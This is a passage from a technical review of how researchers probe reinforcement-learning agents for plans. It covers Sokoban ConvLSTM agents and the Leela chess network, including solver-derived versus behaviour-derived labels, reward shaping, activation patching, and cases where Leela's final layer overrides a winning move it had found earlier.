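RIGHT is the only optimal action in every row, but one, three or four actions fall within the same tolerance ε, depending on the row. A researcher therefore has to set ε according to the agent's own reward and discount. Both Sokoban studies use γ = 0.97, where the tenfold difference in step penalty hardly matters because most of the incentive to finish quickly comes from the discount.

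A researcher can estimate δ by comparing the agent's value output with exact values, but should not set ε high enough to cover the worst errors. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, one king move wins and another only draws, so their true values are 1 and 0. Leela's network valued the winning move at 0.85 and the drawing move at 0.91, and its search settled on a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. If ε were large enough to cover this error, the drawing move would count as optimal.

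How an agent chooses between nearly equal options may depend on how it is built. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that their Sokoban network builds plans by extending paths one cell at a time (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The weights that continue a path straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, which they interpret as a preference for turning only when the way ahead is blocked. Nothing in the reward favours straight paths. If two routes have nearly equal value, such an agent may choose the straighter one every time, and a researcher could mistake this for a different objective.

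### Different rewards, same optimal policy

A solver and an agent can also agree on every action while their rewards differ. The best-known case is potential-based shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states. The new reward for going from s to s′ is the old reward plus

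γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the potential of each state after the first enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s) for the starting state s. Every action's value in s shifts by the same amount, so the gaps between action values, the optimal action set and the ε-optimal set stay the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal action set, but it multiplies every gap by that constant, so ε must be multiplied by it too to keep the ε-optimal set the same.

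Suppose a maze agent loses one point per step, with no discounting, and let Φ(s) be minus the remaining distance to the goal. After shaping, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The optimal policy is still to take a shortest path, so we can't tell which reward the agent has by checking that its actions match a shortest-path solver's. But the values differ, because a state three steps from the goal is worth −3 under the original reward, while every state is worth 0 under the shaped one. A probe trained on the solver's values could therefore fail on an agent whose actions always match the solver's.

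*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem behind this, by Ng, Harada and Russell, which also has a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, there is some environment and original reward for which it makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal. The Sokoban placement reward is close to being potential-based. Without discounting, the +1 and −1 cancel whenever a box goes onto a target and off again, so they only add a constant to every solution. Without the −1, an agent with enough open floor could push a box off its target, walk around it and push it back in six moves, gaining 1 and losing 0.6 in step penalties each time. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the −1 is there to prevent such loops. With γ = 0.97 the cancellation is no longer exact, and the placement reward acts like a reward of 0.03 per step for every box already on a target, which is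 why the 32-move plan scored higher.

Some reward changes other than shaping and rescaling also leave every optimal action set intact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) characterises all the changes that do so in a given environment. Even complete knowledge of the optimal actions can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by such a change. An agent's mistakes can reveal more if it makes those that lose more value less often, because their frequencies then carry information about the gaps in value between actions.

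### Checking the objective before labelling

A researcher can use a solver's action labels without identifying the agent's exact reward, as long as every action the solver might return is also optimal for the agent. Fastest-mate labels meet this condition for an agent rewarded only for winning, since the fastest win is still a win, but the researcher should score predictions against all winning moves. Push-optimal labels don't meet it in the small Sokoban level.

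The first step is to write down the agent's full training objective, including the discount, the time limit and whatever ends an episode, and to give the solver the same objective where possible. If that is impractical, the researcher can score the solver's plans with the agent's reward and compare them with what the agent earned on the same levels. No plan can beat one that is optimal for that reward. In the small level, with the 0.1 step cost and no discount, the push-optimal plan earns 10.1, so if an agent earns 10.3 there, the solver must be optimising something else. The objectives may still differ if the agent never beats the solver, because a weak agent can lose even to a solver with the wrong objective.

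The training reward is also only indirect evidence of what the agent learned to pursue. The researcher should test the agent in states where the candidate objectives share no optimal action and the gaps are well above the agent's estimation error. If the agent consistently makes extra pushes to save moves, move-optimal labels are the better choice. If it falls well short of optimal under every candidate objective, changing the solver's objective will not fix the labels, and the researcher should consider whether the agent plans badly.

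## Agents that plan badly, partly or late

Even a solver with the right objective gives poor labels for an agent that does not find the optimum. Such an agent can have a complete plan that is worse than the solver's, a plan that leaves out some steps, a plan it is still revising, or no plan at all.

Suppose a Sokoban box is four cells to the left of its target, in the same row. The solver pushes it RIGHT four times. The box can also reach the target by a detour of six pushes: UP once, RIGHT four times and DOWN once. Of four agents, the one with the inferior plan takes the detour, and the other three end up pushing the box straight to the target. A researcher uses a probe that reads each agent's planned pushes without error, and counts how many of the solver's pushes the probe recovers.

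| Agent | Pushes in its activations | Solver's pushes recovered | Agent's later pushes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but inferior plan | All six pushes of the detour | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |
| Partial plan | The last two pushes of the direct route | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Plan under revision | The detour now, the direct route two steps later | 0 of 4 now, 4 of 4 later | 0 of 4 now, 4 of 4 later |
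| No plan | None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The probe makes no mistakes, but its first reading scores 0 both for an agent with a full six-push plan and for an agent with no plan. Comparing the reading with the agent's later pushes distinguishes these two cases. Distinguishing a plan that the agent is about to drop from no plan requires reading the activations more than once.

The main evidence on these cases comes from two teams that studied the same type of Sokoban network, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). The network has three layers, each with its own activations for every cell of the board. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Both teams trained it on the game's reward alone, without a solver or a built-in model of the game. Bush and colleagues' agent solves 97.3% of new levels of the kind it trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solves 99.3%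 of such levels, but only 76.6% of a harder set.

### Labels from later behaviour

Bush and colleagues wait until the agent has finished an episode, then label each of the 64 cells at each time step. The label is the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off that cell, or NEVER if it doesn't push another box off it. If the agent pushes one box RIGHT off a cell at step 12 and another box UP off the same cell at step 30, the cell's label is RIGHT through step 12, UP from step 13 to step 30, and NEVER after that. A second set of labels records the direction from which the agent will next step onto each cell.

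These are agent labels, so if the agent takes the six-push detour, the correct answer is the detour. The probe for a cell receives one layer's 32 activations for that cell and returns five scores, one per label. It has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route itself. The researchers trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 from other levels. They gave the baseline probe the raw contents of the same cell, such as a wall, a box or an empty target. They also repeated the test with probes that received a 3×3 block of cells.

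Averaging their results over the five labels gives these macro F1 scores for the second layer:

| Label | Input | One cell | 3×3 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box push | Activations | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| | Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Agent's next visit | Activations | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| | Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The larger block doubles the baseline's score but hardly helps the probe on the activations, so the activations for the single cell already contain most of what that probe needs. But as in the earlier grid example, a probe can beat a linear baseline even if the network has no plan and has only computed useful facts about the level. To show that the activations work as a plan, the researchers had to change them and see whether the agent's route changed too.

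### Complete but inferior plans

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. The probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding a label's weights to a cell's activations pushes the probe's reading towards that label. The researchers added the NEVER weights to cells on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it.

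An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. At layer 3, this happened in 98.8% of attempts for agent routes and 80.6% for box routes. Random weights of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, although the first figure varied widely between sets of weights. The agent formed and carried out the longer plans, which a solver-labelled probe would have marked as wrong.

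Part of the effect came from blocking the short route. When the researchers left out the NEVER weights, success rates fell, especially for agent routes. They also added a direction at only one cell of the long route, so the network must have filled in the rest of the route itself.

The agent sometimes keeps an inferior plan without any intervention on the network. In five levels, the researchers removed a wall after the episode began, which opened a shorter route for a box. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three levels and kept the old one in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

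Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult levels from a standard collection. They trained similar probes, one for the direction in which a box will leave each cell and one for the direction in which the agent will. They then edited the activations to change the probe's reading to a chosen direction, and measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match.

| Probe | F1 | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
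|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The average counts every attempted direction. The best case tries all three alternatives to the original direction and counts a success if any of them works. The researchers introduced the best case because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would get a box stuck, for example against a wall. But three attempts would raise the score anyway. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time. The same calculation for the agent-direction probe gives 20%, so the best-case figures are not evidence that the agent was rejecting bad pushes.

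Differences in what the two experiments edited may explain why the agent-direction information appears to be present but unused, despite the 98.8% success rate for agent routes. Bush and colleagues edited several cells in levels where the agent only had to walk to another part of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the cell where the agent stood, and they point out that the activations for other cells still held the old plan.

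In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues give two more reasons for the low figure. The agent-route activations affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the earlier probes also gave weight to activations that merely correlated with the route. When they edited the agent-route activations directly, 53.2% of attempts succeeded. A weak causal effect can therefore also be a false negative if the researcher edits the wrong activations or tests at moments when the plan doesn't matter.

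### Partial plans

A partial plan can contain correct later steps and still lead to a disastrous first move. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent must first push that box out of the way.

The researchers held the agent still for a few steps at the start. These "thinking steps" gave the network more ticks before its first move. The agent needed none to solve at least half of the levels with corridors 2 cells long, but it needed three when the corridors were 14 cells long. In the illustrated long-corridor levels, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end during the thinking steps. When the route reached the entrance, the planned push of the near box changed.

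Before that moment, a solver-labelled probe would be wrong about the near box, and a researcher who looked only at the first push would conclude that the agent does not plan. The errors elsewhere on the board would be more informative. If the probe matches the solver near the far end of the corridor but not near the entrance, the agent probably has part of the solution.

A further experiment supports this reading. On 200 levels of a similar design, the agent solved none without thinking steps and most of them with enough thinking steps. Adding the probe's weights for a single missing step, such as the agent walking into the corridor, could also make it solve levels it otherwise failed. The weights supplied one piece of the plan, and the network computed the other moves. The intervention's success depended on the layer. At layer 2, adding the weights for the agent entering the corridor worked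 well, but adding those for the direction to push the near box did no better than random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of mistake on ordinary levels. On levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps. They also trained a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick per move, and its probe predicted the next few box moves well but distant ones less well. For the full network, the probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A single score for the whole plan would hide this difference, so researchers should report accuracy by how far ahead each move is.

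### Plans read too early

A network that builds its plan over several ticks will hold unfinished or mistaken routes before it settles on one. In several levels that Bush and colleagues show, the agent first plans to send two boxes to the same target and then redirects one. In others, it plans to push a box through a corridor even though it can't get behind the box, and later finds a way round. A probe that correctly reads the first plan is marked wrong under both solver labels and agent labels, because neither the solver nor the agent follows that route.

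To measure how plans change, the researchers held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes and read its plan at each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 rose over the ticks. The labels stayed the same because the agent was not moving, so the rise must have come from the plan getting closer to what the agent later did.

This alone does not show that the plan was getting better. An agent that settled on a terrible plan and carried it out would also score perfectly against its own behaviour. The evidence of improvement comes from which levels the agent solves. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 6.9% of all the levels tested only with six thinking steps, and 2.2% only without them. Extra time therefore helps on more levels than it hurts, but some revisions make the plan worse.

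Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five steps of each episode from their probe data because the plan was still forming. This suits a test of whether the agent eventually has a plan, but it removes the period in which a researcher could see the network evaluate and discard alternatives. The F1 of 86.4% is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe decodes the plan at the start.

The agent sometimes walks in a loop while it is still planning, returning to its starting point without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so the penalty for a four-step loop is 0.4. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for placing boxes, the loop makes up for this penalty if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point finishing bonus by four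 percentage points. A solver has its whole plan before the first move, so it gains nothing by waiting. At least one step in every loop is a mistake if the solver minimizes moves, but none is if it minimizes pushes.

The box-direction probe had an F1 of 51% at the start of loops, compared with 68% at the same time steps in episodes without pacing. The plan improved faster during loops, by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60. The loops can't have lowered the score directly, since these labels concern only boxes. But the comparison steps came from random episodes, so harder levels could have caused both the pacing and the weaker plans.

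Interventions give better evidence that pacing gives the agent more time to plan. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the agents stood still more, while the total number of steps spent in loops or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some loops remained in all these tests, and the researchers think a small share are accidental.

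Pacing is suboptimal but can be part of successful planning. So a researcher who keeps only the steps where the agent matches a move-counting solver will throw away many of the steps where the plan is changing fastest.

Taufeeque and colleagues also made a level with two equally good paths to a box. The agent went right for three steps, returned to the start and then went left. Accepting either first move as optimal handles the tie but not the turn back, which wastes steps whichever path the solver returns. Agent labels can also be misleading here. If the network started with a complete plan to go right, a probe that read the plan correctly would be marked wrong on the far part of that path, because the agent never reached those cells and they are labelled NEVER. When the researchers edited the activations on the first step to favour one path, the agent followed it without turning back. This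 suggests that in the unedited run the agent had not settled on a path when it began to move.

### What agent labels miss

Labels from later behaviour don't assume that the agent finds the optimum, but they require a long enough record of what it does next. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues use the whole episode. When they trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food from every open cell while ghosts chase it, whole-episode labels gave little evidence of a plan, but labels covering only the next 16 steps worked. One likely reason is that the agent must clear the entire maze, so it will eventually visit almost every open cell, whatever it is planning now.

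The researchers suspect that the agent plans as far as a nearby target, such as a ghost it can eat, and that even the 16-step label only approximates its plan. They chose this label after trying others. Anyone who tries several windows should check the chosen one on new episodes, since one of them may score well by chance.

The form of the label also matters. Bush and colleagues trained other probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10. These probes received a whole layer's activations and had 64 times as many weights as the single-cell probes, yet they beat the raw-board baseline only slightly. The researchers concluded that the network does not store its plan as a timed list of actions. If they had tested only those labels, they might have concluded that it had no plan.

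As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, box-direction labels also leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will walk between them. Two action sequences can therefore have the same labels, so a perfect score on the labels does not show that the network has chosen between the sequences.

Training a probe on agent labels can make abandoned plans harder to see. If the network briefly represents a route and then drops it, the training data label those activations NEVER. The probe may learn to ignore tentative routes, which would make the network appear to settle sooner than it does. It is therefore worth checking whether the wrong arrows on early ticks form a connected route from a box to a target. If they do, and the route later disappears, the probe has probably found a plan that the agent gave up.

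A probe can score highly against agent labels even when the agent's plan is bad. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent repeatedly put one box on a target, removed it and put another box there, and never solved the level. A probe could predict those pushes very well.

Prediction alone also cannot distinguish a plan from a habit. If an agent always follows the wall on its left, a probe might predict its path from activations that merely describe the walls. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger tested how well an agent's internal state predicts its next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. For agents with an explicit planning procedure, access to their plans made prediction much more accurate. For the DRC and a non-planning agent, the researchers could not tell whether the internal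 state contained a plan or just features that were easier to learn from than the raw input.

Tests that change the level can help. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned box route, the decoded plan moved to another route over the next few steps in all five levels they show. They also gave the network boards without an agent, and it still formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes have no F1 score because there is no later behaviour to label on such a board, but they are hard to explain as a readout of the agent's walking habits. This evidence is suggestive because it comes from a small number of handmade levels, and it is stronger when combined with the interventions.

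### Whether the agents search

The two teams agreed that the DRC has a plan that affects its actions, but at first they disagreed on whether it searches for one. Bush and colleagues concluded that it uses something like a parallel bidirectional search. In their pictures of decoded plans, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent drops routes that prove impossible. The finding that longer corridors required more thinking steps fits this account.

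Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition of search, which requires an agent to generate several possible plans, evaluate their outcomes and select the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not do this, partly because they could not find values for separate plans in its activations. Probes on a whole layer recovered the network's overall value estimate almost perfectly, but the researchers think these probes were probably measuring how many steps the agent had left.

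Their other reason was that the number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level did not correlate with the number of states A* had to examine. As they acknowledge, the agent may still search with a different heuristic, so the result shows only that its effort does not resemble A*'s. The lack of correlation also makes A*'s effort a poor way to choose levels that will be hard for the agent. The length of the shortest solution was more useful, since levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

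In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues moved closer to the other team's view. They found that the network extends routes from both ends, backs out of dead ends and can hold two competing routes until one suppresses the other. When they removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network therefore selects among alternatives, but this does not quite meet their earlier definition, because the competing activations do not record each route's length. The network tends to choose whichever route connects a box to a target first. That is usually the shorter route, but when it isn't, the agent can end up with a complete plan that no optimal solver would return.

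## Chess positions with a single winning line

One way to deal with weak play is to take labels from the agent's later behaviour. In their study of the chess network Leela, Jenner and colleagues instead used the solver's labels, but only on puzzles where those labels were likely to describe Leela too.

The researchers studied Leela's network without the engine's search, so the network picks each move in a single pass through 15 layers. A similar network that plays without search has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move at the square where the piece will land.

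### One filter for three problems

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variations have at least three moves. They count each side's moves separately, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

In a Lichess puzzle, only one move wins at each of the player's turns. This removes ties and makes differences in objective less important, because a solver that looks for the fastest win and an agent that looks for any win must choose the same move. The exception is immediate checkmate, which several moves may give, so a third move that ends the game can still be tied. The third move also depends on the opponent's reply. For some experiments, the researchers therefore kept only puzzles where the reply was fairly obvious, meaning a much weaker chess network gave it a probability of at least 50%.

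Puzzles that Leela failed to solve were filtered out. A puzzle was kept only if Leela, given each position along the winning line, assigned a probability of at least 50% to every one of the player's moves.

They used the weaker network again to remove puzzles that a simple heuristic might solve. It has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. If it gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, they dropped the puzzle. This step removed most of the discarded puzzles and left 22,500, or 2.5% of the original set. They chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not bias the findings by adjusting them after seeing the interpretability results.

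The weak network is an imperfect test for heuristics. Leela is about 280 times larger and can store many more patterns, so it may solve some of the remaining puzzles with a heuristic that the weak network never learned.

### Evidence for the third move

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds by no more than 0.2. The two boards differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but hardly affects the weak network's.

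They then pasted activations from the corrupted board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The strongest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the corrupted square, averaged only 0.55.

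Attention heads are the components that carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In head L12H12, one of these weights controls how much information passes from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

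Other heads connect squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked information from leaving the move's target square through the rook heads. On puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. This suggests that Leela works out some of the consequences of the third move before it chooses the first.

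Finally, they trained a probe to predict the target square of the third move, given that of the first. It was 92% accurate on activations after layer 12, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela was 15% accurate. A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so even the untrained network's activations contain useful information about the board.

As with the Sokoban probes, beating this baseline might only show that the trained network has computed useful facts, such as which squares are under attack. The patching and attention experiments are therefore essential to the argument, because they show that information at the third move's square affects the choice of the first move.

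### What the filter leaves out

The filter changed the mix of puzzles. The first two moves had the same target square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. That works out to about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared square surviving the filter, compared with 0.8% of the others. Puzzles with a shared square often involve sacrifices, where the player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be especially difficult for the weak network.

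The results were weaker when the first two target squares differed. The L12H12 result reversed in those puzzles, where zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The evidence that this head carries information back from the third move therefore comes mainly from puzzles where the first two target squares are the same.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) divided the puzzles more finely, labeling each by the squares its moves land on and numbering those squares in order of first appearance. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the third move lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73. No head had a strong effect in 123 puzzles. When all three moves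 landed on one square, two other heads mattered more than L12H12.

The same pattern appeared for later moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's second reply lands on the third move's square and the fifth move goes elsewhere. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent just moved to. Averaging over all puzzles hides these differences, and filtering the puzzles differently would change the average. Cruz could also decode the seventh move from Leela's activations, with accuracy that was low but higher than for an untrained network.

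Reweighting the groups to match their original proportions would not fully correct for the filter, because within each group it keeps only the puzzles that are hard for the weak network and manageable for Leela. The choice of corrupted boards adds another selection effect, since it favours details that the weak network overlooks. The figure of 1.88 therefore describes Leela's response to this kind of change in this kind of position.

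Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They did not identify the algorithm behind the look-ahead or test for search. Testing for search would require positions with at least two promising lines, which a filter for unique solutions tends to exclude.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised in 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek showed that when Leela plays a wrong move in a puzzle, it has often still found the winning line. Keeping only the puzzles that Leela solves therefore excludes many in which it found the winning line, along with those in which it did not.

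They used the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose at each layer. To read layer 9, they ran the network up to that layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's usual output stage. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps, which the output stage needs. In one puzzle, the winning move, a rook sacrifice, had a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the final output. Leela gave a higher final probability to a safe rook check that leads to a roughly equal position.

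The researchers call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Using a difficulty filter like the earlier one, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves were played. Leela could therefore play the rest of the line if someone else made the first move.

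| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the third-move probe | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the correct move, second-to-last layer | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Leela's average forecast of a win before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |

The probe results suggest that Leela represents the winning line in many forgotten puzzles. But the researchers gave the probe the target square of the correct first move, because Leela's own choice was wrong. The 79% therefore measures how well the probe can find the continuation when given that square, and does not establish that Leela had chosen that line.

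The attention experiment gives more direct evidence. As in solved puzzles, zeroing the single L12H12 weight lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

Sandmann and colleagues then tested whether the correct move's top ranking depended on this weight. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer and patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the weight dropped the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the other weights. Also zeroing a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds because the information may also take other routes, but they do not establish that look-ahead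 produced the correct move in every forgotten puzzle.

Leela's forecasts complicate the claim that it had solved these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it forecast a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. But the researchers obtained these forecasts by playing each move and running the network again. Before the first move, Leela's average forecast was a 21.6% chance of winning, and it rated a loss more likely than a win. It had information about the winning line, but its final evaluation did not rate the position as won.

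The low forecast is consistent with the move Leela plays. The researchers weighted the forecast after each legal move by the probability Leela gave that move, and the average chance of winning was 23.0%, close to the direct forecast. The forecast therefore seems to reflect how well Leela is likely to play from the position, where it will probably miss the winning move.

### Checking the training target

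Leela may instead have chosen the right move for its own training objective, which does not directly reward solving puzzles. In training, Leela's engine plays games against itself, using the network to guide a search, and the network learns to predict what share of the search's visits each move receives. If the search also favoured the safe move, the solver's answer would be the wrong label for what Leela computes, even though the safe move gives up the win.

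Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on every puzzle. In forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of them. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the second-to-last layer's probabilities were closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output's were. The training objective therefore favours the puzzle's solution, so Leela's final choice is also a mistake by that standard.

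However, these positions probably never appeared in training, so the network may never have had a chance to correct these mistakes. Also, according to Jenner and colleagues, an earlier network generated the training data for this version of Leela. Sandmann and colleagues used the finished network to guide the search, and a weaker one might have given the correct move fewer visits.

The final layer is still useful overall. Reading the move from the second-to-last layer instead would solve 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but only 76.7% of those that Leela solves. This would gain about 3,800 puzzles and lose about 5,500. The final layer also raises Leela's estimated playing strength from 1670 to 2268 on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system.

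### What follows for labels

A wrong move is weak evidence that a network did not compute the right one. If a researcher discards every puzzle that Leela fails, they can't find cases where it computed the winning line but played another move. Using Leela's move as the label causes a similar problem, because a probe that correctly finds the winning line would be marked wrong. The solver's label is more useful in these positions, even though Leela plays a different move.

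This doesn't make a solver's labels reliable for every failure, because a network may have no trace of the winning line in many failed positions. Requiring Leela to play the later moves correctly, as Sandmann and colleagues did, is one way to find failures worth examining. A researcher can then test for the winning line in those positions and report the results separately from those for solved positions.

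Evidence that Leela looks ahead also does not show that it will play the winning move. Suppose a researcher has shown that the attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move back to the first. That information may raise the winning move's probability from 1% to 6%, while another part of the network gives a different move 60%. The researcher would then be wrong to predict the winning move, even with an accurate description of the head. Predicting Leela's move also requires knowing how later layers combine this information with the rest of the information in the network.

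### How far to trust the earlier layers

The evidence for forgotten solutions depends partly on the logit lens, which applies Leela's output stage to earlier layers. That stage was trained on the last layer's output, and earlier layers may store information differently, so an apparent change in the preferred move could be a readout error.

Several results suggest that the readings are meaningful. When the researchers played games with each layer's moves, later layers generally played better. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks. The second-to-last layer contains information that helps find the winning move. When its move probabilities guided the engine's search, with a budget of eight positions, the engine found the correct move in 75.3% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 53.7% when it used the final output.

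An early correct answer is less clearly the result of look-ahead. Leela's early layers tend to favour captures, and many puzzle solutions begin with one. In one forgotten puzzle, the solution is a queen capture that forces checkmate on the next move. This capture was already the top choice after the first layer, with a probability of 62.9%, long before the layers where the look-ahead effects appear. A preference for captures is a more likely explanation for that early choice than a calculation of the mate.

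In the final output for the same puzzle, the queen capture had a probability of 35.99%, and the pawn move that beat it had 36.12%. In a count of forgotten puzzles, this near-tie has the same weight as the rook sacrifice that fell from 88% to 12%.

The evidence is stronger when the correct move still ranks first late in the network. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, it ranked first after the final layer's attention heads, just before that layer's last processing step. In these puzzles, the move must lose first place in that last step, although this alone does not explain why it ranked first before then.

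### Does Leela prefer safety?

Sandmann and colleagues argue that the late layers override correct solutions because Leela has learned to prefer safe play. In their general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The share was 87.3% in the larger forgotten set, but that figure is less informative because the difficulty filter already favours sacrifices. Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the puzzles in that larger set.

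To measure the preference for safety, the researchers used handcrafted scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. These scores rate features such as each king's safety and each side's threats. For each layer, they calculated the average change in a score across moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. For instance, if a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

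On positions from ordinary games, the late layers shifted towards protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the explanation, but it could also happen because better moves tend to be safer. To test for a causal effect, for each preference the researchers found a direction in the activations that increased it, then steered the network by pushing the activations along or against that direction.

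The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer. On the general puzzles, it raised the share that Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it. Random directions had much smaller effects, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result.

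Part of the improvement may come from steering Leela towards captures, checks and sacrifices. The solution starts with one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so favouring them would help even if safety had nothing to do with Leela's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that scores more closely associated with these moves tended to work better for steering. All four of their safety scores worked better than this association predicted, though the score for the safety of Leela's own king did so only slightly.

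The steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. By the reported percentages, these are a little under half of the 519 new solutions. In these puzzles, the logit lens had found no solution for a later layer to suppress, so the steering must do more than release suppressed solutions. It must also be able to make Leela choose winning moves that had not been its top choice at any layer.

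Steering at a much earlier layer gives the researchers' account some further support. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set, and about three quarters of the increase in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. This suggests the steering mostly weakened the final layer's effect rather than helping earlier layers find the solution.

The experiments give good evidence that the final layer can displace a correct move and that steering towards riskier play can often restore it, but weaker evidence that Leela itself uses anything like Stockfish's measure of safety. A useful disagreement state would have a winning capture that carries no risk, since a preference for quiet moves would count against the capture and a preference for safety would not. Positions where the only good move is a quiet defence would be another test, because steering towards aggression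 should make Leela play them worse.

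## Simple rules that agree with optimal play

It is hard to tell whether an agent prefers safe moves or quiet ones, and whether it is planning or following a heuristic. A heuristic can choose the solver's move in every position tested without working out the consequences of any move.

The argument that this leads to false positives has three premises:

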